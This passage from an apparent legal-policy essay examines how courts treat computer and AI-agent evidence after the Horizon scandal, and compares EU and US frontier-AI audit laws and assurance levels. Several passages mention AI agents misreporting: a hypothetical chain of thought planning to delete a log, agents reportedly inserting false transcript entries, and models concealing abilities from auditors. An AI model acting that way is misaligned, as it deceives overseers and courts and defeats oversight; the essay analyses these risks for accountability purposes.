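Section 69 might not have prevented the sub-postmasters' convictions. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working, so the Post Office could perhaps have satisfied the section with evidence from a manager who had seen no trouble with Horizon. The section was also in force in the 1990s, when the Post Office prosecuted people over an earlier program called Capture. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords in March 2026 that Capture had depended on corrupted floppy disks and that the first of those convictions was going to the Court of Appeal. Still, section 69 would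 have required somebody to vouch for Horizon, and the defence could have questioned that person.

The government began a review in January 2025. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* invited views on whether to treat text messages and social media posts differently from evidence that software generates. The ministry warned that making prosecutors prove that every device works could delay cases, including fraud and rape cases. It also blamed the Horizon convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a new presumption would not prevent. That is a fair point about dishonest prosecutors, but the ministry conceded that a change might help defendants question the evidence and put more of the onus on the party supplying it.

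Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records an attempt to bring section 69 back. Baroness Chakrabarti proposed the amendment in February 2026 and withdrew it after ministers suggested there might be another way. *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), by the law reform charity JUSTICE, supported admissibility requirements for computer evidence. By the next debate, on 10 March, peers expected the government to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. Parallel Parliament quotes one complaint that this would leave the "absurdity" of the presumption in place, and Baroness Kidron called the plan a quick fix. Parallel Parliament also reproduces her earlier reply to the argument that computer evidence is too common for the law to change, in which she asked how something so pervasive could remain above the law.

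Another minister, Lord Stockwood, has hinted at changing the presumption itself, according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. But the presumption appears to remain the law in late 2026. The Starmer government issued the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* in 2025, and it was still labelled "closed call for evidence" after that government left office in 2026.

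Neither the old section nor the presumption suits AI very well. A language model can report a payment that never happened while its hardware and software work as intended, so proof that "the computer was operating properly" is weak evidence that its answer is true. *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence*, an academic response to the review, calls both rules outdated for systems that produce uncertain, probabilistic outputs.

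### American rules on machine records

In US federal courts, the party offering a record must first authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party claims. One way to do this, under Rule 901(b)(9), is with evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it "produces an accurate result". For security camera footage, a witness might explain where the camera was, how it stored its recordings and how the owner checked its clock.

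Rule 902(13), in force since 2017, lets a qualified person authenticate a computer-generated record by written certificate instead of testifying in court. The party must give notice and let the other side inspect the record and certificate before trial. The certificate establishes only that the record is authentic, so the opponent can still raise other objections or dispute its accuracy before the jury. This procedure saves time when nobody seriously doubts the system. A certificate from the Post Office about Horizon would have been no better than a manager's assurance under section 69 unless the defence could also see the error logs.

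Rule 901(b)(9) combines two questions that matter separately for AI: whether a file came from the system, and whether its contents are true. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses an October 2025 memo in which the reporter of the federal evidence committee considered this confusion of authentication with reliability. The reporter cautioned that abolishing the rule could have unintended effects on simple machine-generated evidence.

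Hearsay is a separate objection. It requires an out-of-court "statement", which under the federal rules only a person can make. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the defendant claimed that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. Prosecutors offered a Google Earth image in which the program had placed a marker at the agents' GPS coordinates. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the marker was not hearsay because the program had placed it, although a marker placed and labelled by hand would have been. The court treated malfunction and tampering as matters for authentication.

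A Horizon shortfall combines a sub-postmaster's own statement of the cash count with an expected balance calculated by Horizon. American hearsay rules would have excluded neither figure, because a prosecutor can use defendants' own statements against them and a computer's calculation is not a person's statement. English criminal law also limits hearsay to what people represent, though Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the Lords that computer evidence is hearsay (speech on Parallel Parliament). His claim is stronger where the output depends on what people typed in, because English law then generally requires proof that their information was accurate.

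### Can a model make a statement?

The American reasoning fits instruments well. A thermometer has no reason to mislead anyone, and a technician can test it against a known temperature. The reasoning also fits a language model's wording, but not all of the model's uses. If an AI agent writes "the customer approved this payment", the sentence is probably not hearsay under the text of the rules, because no person has made an assertion.

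Yet the hearsay rule exists because an absent speaker may have misperceived events, forgotten them, lied or spoken ambiguously, and the other side cannot question them. A model's account can go wrong in similar ways. The model may misread a document, lose information from early in a long task, or have learned in training to give accounts that graders reward. Questioning it later is a poor substitute for cross-examination, because it may read the transcript and generate a plausible explanation that played no part in its original decision.

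In a public comment to the federal committee, Becker (2026) argued that AI outputs are neither testimony nor expressions of human opinion. This is a sound reading of the current rules, but it does not settle how a court should test such outputs. The law professor Andrea Roth argued in "Machine Testimony" (2017) that machines' claims can have hidden dangers of their own and may need safeguards designed for them.

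Whether an agent's statement must be true to be useful as evidence depends on why a party offers it. Suppose the agent's chain of thought includes "I will delete the log before anyone looks". A party could use this to show that the model produced a plan to conceal something, particularly if it then tried to delete the log. The sentence is evidence of the plan even if the model was wrong about whether anyone would look. But "The customer approved this payment" helps the developer only if it is true.

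At least three questions remain unsettled:

- Must the party offering a model's account prove that the model reports its own actions accurately, or only that the words came from the model?
- If a developer's instructions dictated the sentence, should a court treat it as the developer's statement?
- If a company lets an agent speak to customers for it, do the agent's messages count as the company's own admissions? The rule on admissions refers to employees and agents, but lawyers ordinarily use "agent" to mean a person or an organisation.

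### Proposed Rule 707

Draft Federal Rule 707 would apply to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness and that Rule 702 would govern if a witness testified to it. The court could admit the evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements for expert testimony. The draft exempts simple scientific instruments and would not change the definition of hearsay.

National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the committee's example of a malpractice case in which a party offers an AI report concluding that a doctor missed a diagnosis. Another doctor giving the same opinion would have to satisfy Rule 702. According to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), a party can now offer such output by showing that it is relevant and authentic, usually without a hearing on reliability. Supporters of the draft want to close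 this gap.

In May 2025, the Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing the draft rule. Williams (2026) reports that the department thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the draft addressed speculative future needs. The American Bar Association also considers the draft redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). But Rule 702 refers to a witness, so it may not cover a printout offered without one.

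Other critics thought the draft too broad. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) complained that it left "machine" undefined, so that, read literally, it could cover any computer printout. The American Association for Justice feared that courts would apply the higher standard to location data and surveillance footage that they now admit routinely. These objections overlook that the draft covers only evidence that would need an expert if a witness gave it. But with that limit, the rule might well not have covered Horizon, because an accounting balance is arithmetic that a bookkeeper could report without being an expert.

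Some commentators worried that a litigant without much money might have to hire a specialist to meet the rule or to contest the other side's evidence. A richer opponent could use the hearing to cause delay. *Ai Forensic Tools* adds that developers may refuse to disclose the training data and validation studies such a hearing would require. Under the draft, that refusal should count against the party offering the output, which would improve on the English presumption.

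The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* reports that on 7 May 2026 the committee declined to advance the draft. The committee also declined to publish a separate proposal on deepfakes, under which a party that offered some evidence that AI had fabricated an item could make the other side prove it was authentic. In June the Standing Committee, which supervises the evidence committee, sent Rule 707 back for revision and further study.

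*Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) reports that the evidence committee was considering the results of a survey of nearly 1,000 judges and organising a symposium. LexVisio reports that a small conference on the draft is due in autumn 2026. *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) estimates that any version is more than three years from taking effect, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI project. Rule 707 is therefore not yet binding, but it is a guide to what a careful judge might ask for.

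### An AI agent's transcript in court

A court should not admit all of an agent's transcript on the same foundation, even though it can look like one continuous record. In the earlier hypothetical, a company's AI agent sent the company's savings to a fraudster. The developer now offers a transcript to show that the customer approved the payment. The table separates three kinds of evidence that the developer might present together.

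| Evidence | Example | Foundation it needs | Would Rule 707 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log kept by outside software | "14:03: $48,000 sent to account X" | Proof that the software records actions accurately and that the agent could not alter or supply its entries | Perhaps not, if the log only records events |
| The model's own statement | "The customer approved this payment" | Proof that the model wrote it; if offered as true, also evidence that the model reports such facts accurately | Unclear; an account of events may not resemble expert evidence |
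| A second model's summary | "The agent stayed within its authority" | The underlying records, the instructions to the second model, and tests of its accuracy on similar material | Probably, because the summary interprets the evidence |

An engineer could use a Rule 902(13) certificate to explain where the log's recorder runs, what it captures and what happens when it fails. Rule 902(14) allows a certificate that a copy is identical to the original, which is often checked by comparing hashes. That certificate doesn't establish that the original is accurate. In the Hugging Face investigation, some agents had put false entries into transcripts that OpenAI recorded separately. The engineer should say which fields the recorder observed directly and which it copied from text the agent supplied. The bank's record of the $48,000 would be better corroboration than a second copy of the developer's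 log.

The log can authenticate the model's statement by showing that the model produced those words at 14:02, but it cannot show that the customer had approved anything. To prove approval, the developer should look for the customer's message or a click recorded by the approval screen. If it has only the model's statement, it could test the model on several hundred payments for which independent records exist and count how often the model reports an approval that was never given. A low error rate would help, but the rate that matters is the one for disputed payments because, as with Horizon, the payments that reach court are not a random sample.

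A customer's message in the transcript is a person's words, so it needs separate analysis. "Pay this invoice" is an instruction, which the developer could offer to show that the customer gave it. "I checked the supplier yesterday" is an assertion, and it would be hearsay if a party offered it to prove that the customer had checked, unless an exclusion or exception applied. The developer could use the customer's own statement against the customer.

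The second model's summary needs the most support. Federal Rule 1006 allows a summary of admissible records that are too bulky to examine conveniently in court, if the other side can have the originals. A list of payment times and amounts fits that rule. A finding that the agent "stayed within its authority" goes beyond it, because the second model has interpreted the customer's instructions. A human expert could present that finding after checking the transcripts, and Rule 703 might let the expert consult the summary. Without an expert, the developer would have to persuade the judge that the second model's method was reliable. A certificate that the software ran normally would not be enough.

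In an English criminal court, a prosecutor might offer the same log and rely on the presumption that the recorder worked. That presumption could not sensibly cover the model's claim about the approval, because a model that is working properly can still invent an approval. A defendant who disputes the claim would need the outside log and the customer's original messages, much as the sub-postmasters needed Fujitsu's records of errors in Horizon.

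## Audit laws in the European Union and the United States: what regulators can demand

The sub-postmasters needed a civil lawsuit to get Fujitsu's records of errors in Horizon. A regulator with the right powers can demand such records before anyone sues. The European Union has given its regulator such powers over frontier AI. American states have relied more on published safety plans and, in Illinois, on audits that developers arrange themselves.

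The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. Its power to evaluate models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before making a formal request, so outsiders may not hear of an inquiry when it starts.

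The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Governor JB Pritzker said publicly that he would sign it, according to the blog anintent. Its audit duty covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations. California enacted two laws on 9 September 2026. Under the first, the state will designate qualified auditors (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The second requires certain AI auditors to register (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

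| Law | Outside examination | Main date | Largest penalty for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission or its experts may evaluate a model | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit by a firm the developer hires | 1 January 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary | Criteria for auditors due by 1 January 2028 | None |
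| California AB 1405 | Voluntary, but the auditor must register | 1 January 2029 | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | None required | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill in Congress, so no federal agency can use it to demand anything. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary.

### What the regulator may see

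Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the technical documentation a developer must keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, or if a systemic risk needs investigating, Article 92 allows the AI Office or independent experts to evaluate the model itself. Blue Note Logic's *Power to conduct evaluations* gives the wording on access, which covers APIs (interfaces that let software query a model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission must state its legal basis, its reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

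The European Commission has adopted detailed rules for these evaluations. A draft of its procedural rules would have let it inspect a model's weights and hosting infrastructure as well as its source code, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. Access to the weights and hosting infrastructure would be particularly useful because an inspector could then check whether the tested model is the one customers use, which AVERI could not do in Google's double-blind pilot.

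Article 78 requires the Commission and its experts to keep trade secrets, including source code, confidential and to request only what is strictly necessary. It restricts what they may disclose more than what they may read, so a developer cannot refuse a request merely because the material is secret. The public, however, may learn little from the evaluation.

In Illinois, the auditor sees more than the state does. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both can request access to the report, but the act allows the developer to make the same redactions in what it shows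 them.

The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. At Anthropic, METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The Illinois act gives the auditor no such right, and the developer may bind the auditor to confidentiality.

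The state may still obtain the full report some other way. The act exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators evidently thought the state might obtain them, perhaps during a lawsuit.

California's regulator will normally see even less. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and nobody has to publish it or send it to the state. Officials can obtain information when they investigate a complaint against an auditor. Auditors designated under SB 813 must report to the state every year on their methods, funding and governance, but not on their findings.

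### Checking the company's account

Neither Illinois nor California law specifies how far an auditor may rely on the developer's word. The Illinois act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Under professional auditing standards, a written representation is not sufficient evidence on its own, so an auditor who relied only on the developer's answers about training would arguably breach the act. But in the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually refers to standards for auditing financial accounts. An auditor could reply that the best practice in AI is to accept such answers, as METR did with OpenAI in 2025, and the act does not name a body to settle the question.

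The Illinois audit covers the act's whole section on safety frameworks, the published plans in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risk. That section also forbids materially false statements about the risk. An auditor who takes this seriously has to compare the developer's public statements with its internal evidence and check whether staff follow the plan. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail.

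Interviews could help, but employees take a risk by talking to auditors. The act protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general, the emergency management agency, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but it does not list auditors. An engineer who tells the auditor that a monitor was off for a weekend may have to depend on the state's general whistleblower law.

California's AB 1405 deals better than Illinois's law with evidence the auditor could not get. According to the text reproduced by CalMatters, a registered auditor must describe any matter within the scope that it did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems or access available to it. Financial auditors report scope limitations in a similar way. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own standards instead of this requirement. Illinois requires only the methodology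 and the nature of the information reviewed, so a reader could learn from an Illinois report that the auditor examined training logs but not that half of them were missing. But California does not require anyone to publish the auditor's description of what it did not assess or could not get.

If the Commission doubts a developer's answer, it can ask for more documents under Article 91 of the AI Act, then test the model under Article 92. METR had no such power over OpenAI in 2025. The Act does not require the Commission to verify every statement, so the quality of an evaluation will depend on how often the Commission uses these powers.

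### Who answers for a false statement

Suppose a developer tells the Commission, in reply to an Article 91 request, that none of its graders read a model's chain of thought during training, and it later turns out that one did. The Commission can fine the developer under Article 101 for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, whether the error was intentional or negligent. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. This provision concerns requests from the Commission, so it would not cover the same answer given to an outside evaluator.

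Illinois forbids developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk or about how they are following their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to public statements, so it might cover an answer to an auditor. But the act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption might well have covered Anthropic's mistaken answer to METR about training pressure in 2025, which Anthropic corrected after looking further. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the act, and people harmed by a model cannot sue under it. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered, and a much smaller share for the largest developers.

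Illinois requires the lead auditor to sign the results, but the act's penalties apply to developers, not auditors. An auditor who negligently approved a developer's work could still face a claim under other law, such as breach of contract. California can remove an auditor from its register for violating AB 1405 and refer the case to the attorney general, after notice and a chance to respond. This could end the auditor's business in the state, but it would not compensate anyone who relied on the report.

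California's legislators also considered giving audits much more influence in court. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes an earlier version of the bill, under which a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model. Much like a defendant facing the English presumption that computers work, an injured person would have had to rebut this presumption, probably with evidence that the developer held.

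The enacted text is more cautious. In a case about harm from AI, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A court may therefore treat the audit as relevant, but the law does not set its weight. The provision also concerns the fact that an audit took place, so a developer that wanted to prove the auditor's findings true would still have to deal with the rules on hearsay and expert evidence.

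### Undisclosed evidence and penalties

The Commission cannot fine a developer based on evidence the developer had no chance to answer. Before imposing a fine under Article 101, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also gives people access to their file, subject to legitimate confidentiality. In *Aalborg Portland* (2004), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could not rely on an incriminating document it had failed to disclose, but that the finding could stand if other evidence proved the same point.

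This would be easy to apply to training logs, which the developer already has. It would be harder if the Commission's experts tested a model with secret questions, because the developer's side would need to see the questions, as Google's side would in a trial over AVERI's test. In competition cases the Commission sometimes shows confidential data only to a company's outside advisers, and it could do the same here.

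In Illinois, the attorney general would have to prove a violation in a civil action. A heavily redacted audit report would be weak evidence, but the attorney general could ask the court to order the developer to produce the full report and the records behind it, under a protective order if they needed to stay confidential. The act lists failure to have the required audit as a ground for a penalty but does not separately list denying the auditor access, so the attorney general would probably have to argue that an audit done without the necessary records is not the audit the law requires.

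### Compulsory investigation

On 30 September 2026, Reuters reported that a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices and can investigate a company without its agreement.

The FTC's main tool is the civil investigative demand, which can require documents, written answers under oath and testimony. Lying under oath is a crime. The FTC can send a demand to anyone who may have relevant evidence, so it could ask an evaluator for the unredacted version of a report published only in part. The recipient can challenge the demand, and the FTC has to go to court to enforce it, but the recipient cannot refuse solely because the information is secret.

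An FTC investigation is less useful than an Illinois audit for deciding whether a model is safe. The FTC investigates possible violations of the law, and it might close a case for lack of evidence, staff or jurisdiction. The public often cannot tell which, because the FTC generally has to keep the material it compels confidential. An Illinois auditor has to state a conclusion every year, even if nobody suspects a problem.

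If the FTC brings a case, it has to prove it before a court or an administrative judge, and the company can challenge the evidence. The FTC usually cannot obtain a civil penalty for a company's first deceptive practice, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. A developer that publicly promised outside assessments under the White House accord and then secretly blocked them might have deceived its customers, so the accord could have some legal effect even though nobody can enforce the accord itself.

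### How much assurance the laws require

A law can require an audit without specifying how confident the auditor must be in the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the required confidence explicit. The levels describe confidence in a conclusion, so an auditor could reach a very high level of assurance that a company's safeguards are bad.

| Level | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor takes on trust | What could still deceive the auditor |
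|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with chain of thought and with filters on or off; some internal information | Most company statements, including those about training | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals; samples of training logs; records of computing use, incidents and decisions; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Hidden training runs and long-running concealment |
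| AAL-3, high | All models, training data and safety communications; any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Compromised monitoring, tampered hardware or collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records across the company; hardware samples; staff and buildings at short notice | Almost nothing | Entirely new methods of evasion, or unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

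At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model being audited is the one in use. At AAL-3, several auditors work with the company for years and watch major training runs as they happen. Their records of computing use should reveal any large run the company has not disclosed.

AAL-4 is meant for situations where each side expects the other to cheat, such as an agreement between the United States and China. Several independently chosen teams would check the same facts, inspect hardware (destroying some samples to look for tampering) and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if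 investment began soon, though they were uncertain about both dates.

Illinois has not adopted these levels, but its audit is as broad as AAL-2. It covers company practices, including how the developer manages the risks of models it uses only internally. How deep the audit must go is less certain, because the act sets no minimum length and does not mention repeating tests or interviewing staff. It guarantees access to "materials", which may or may not include the ability to query a model. An audit that complies with the act could therefore reach AAL-2 or be closer to AAL-1, depending on how demanding the auditor is. The act also lets the developer pay for the audit, but an audit funded this way could not reach AAL-3, which requires the money to come from someone else.

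The Commission could obtain access comparable to AAL-3 for one model, especially if it can inspect the weights. But Article 92 provides for evaluations, whereas AAL-3 requires years of continuous oversight. A developer's practices could therefore change after the Commission's experts leave.

Neither California law sets an assurance level for audits. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*. The final law has neither. A company may describe an audit by a state-designated organisation without telling customers how deep the audit went. New York's RAISE Act and California's earlier law on frontier AI, SB 53, do not require even an AAL-1 audit.

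### Access under the EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models with systemic risk, but it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. Developers can also sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for showing how they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they cannot find qualified evaluators. They also agree not to store or analyse the evaluators' test questions and results without permission. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Commission takes a company's commitments under it into account when setting a fine.

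The code promises evaluators "appropriate" access without defining it precisely. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels to match three descriptions of good practice in the code:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Matching term in the code | When it might be enough |
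|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries and outputs | Minimal | "Best practice" | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Limited access to internals | Substantial | "The state of the art" | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | Full access to internals, including retraining | Comprehensive | "More innovative" | A step change, or a release that depends on the results |

They treat time separately, which is sensible because two days of full access may be worth less than a month of ordinary access. For example, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

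The similar names are easy to confuse. The access levels describe what an evaluator gets when testing a model for dangerous abilities, while the assurance levels describe how well an auditor knows a company. An evaluator with AL3 access could examine every number inside a model without learning whether the company's monitors were turned on.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the standards behind their levels may change. They also read the code as allowing a signatory to satisfy the word "appropriate" with any of the three kinds of practice. A developer could therefore argue that AL1 was enough even for a major release. The Commission may have to reject that argument before AL2 becomes the norm.

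### Cost, security and the supply of auditors

Cost is the easiest objection to answer for the companies these laws cover. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more and that the highest levels would cost several million dollars a year, though they call the figures very uncertain. A company with revenue of $500 million would spend about 0.2% of it on a $1 million audit. The estimates may be too low for an incident investigation, because the roughly $400,000 of computing in the Hugging Face case would use most or all of an AAL-1 budget, not counting the investigators' pay.

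The state's cost of running the register could be a bigger problem for small auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports an official estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of it. The final law lets the state charge registration fees up to the reasonable cost of running the register. If that cost were $5 million a year and 50 auditors split it equally, each would pay $100,000 a year, a much heavier burden for a small nonprofit than for a large accounting firm.

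Security is a more serious objection. An evaluator who can retrain a model or study its filters learns how to get around them, and a thief or dishonest employee could use that knowledge. Even limited access to internals can reveal a model's size. An evaluator who works with several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods other industries use, such as accounts that expire automatically, secure reading rooms, staff screening and logs of every file opened.

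Illinois accepts this objection almost completely. Its developers can require auditors to work on company premises and can restrict them from taking notes, copying material or keeping it. These rules reduce the risk of a leak but make the audit harder to check later. In California, AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for ten years, which is better for a court or a second auditor. To satisfy both laws with one audit, a firm would have to negotiate an exception to any ban on keeping material.

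Developers also worry about the staff time that access takes. Charnock and colleagues suggest adopting common standards to shorten negotiations and assigning one employee to coordinate each evaluation. These measures would help with routine work, but someone who understands the training system would still have to answer the difficult questions.

The shortage of auditors may be the hardest problem to solve by 2028. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* quotes Illinois lawmaker Daniel Didech as saying that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the work. Lawmakers also moved the start from 2027 to 2028. These firms could plausibly check whether a company followed its own procedures, as accounting firms do in other industries. It is less clear that they could determine whether a model is hiding an ability, since few organisations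 have tried.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists in fields such as security and biology. Illinois allows this, since it requires the auditor to have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. But many of those people have worked for the developers. AB 1405 bars people from an audit if, during the previous 12 months, they were materially involved in its subject as the company's employees. Illinois bars an auditor if either the auditor or the developer has a financial interest in the other. Accenture expects to invest at least $1 billion in its work with Anthropic, so it would need to show that this investment is not such an interest before it could audit Anthropic in Illinois.
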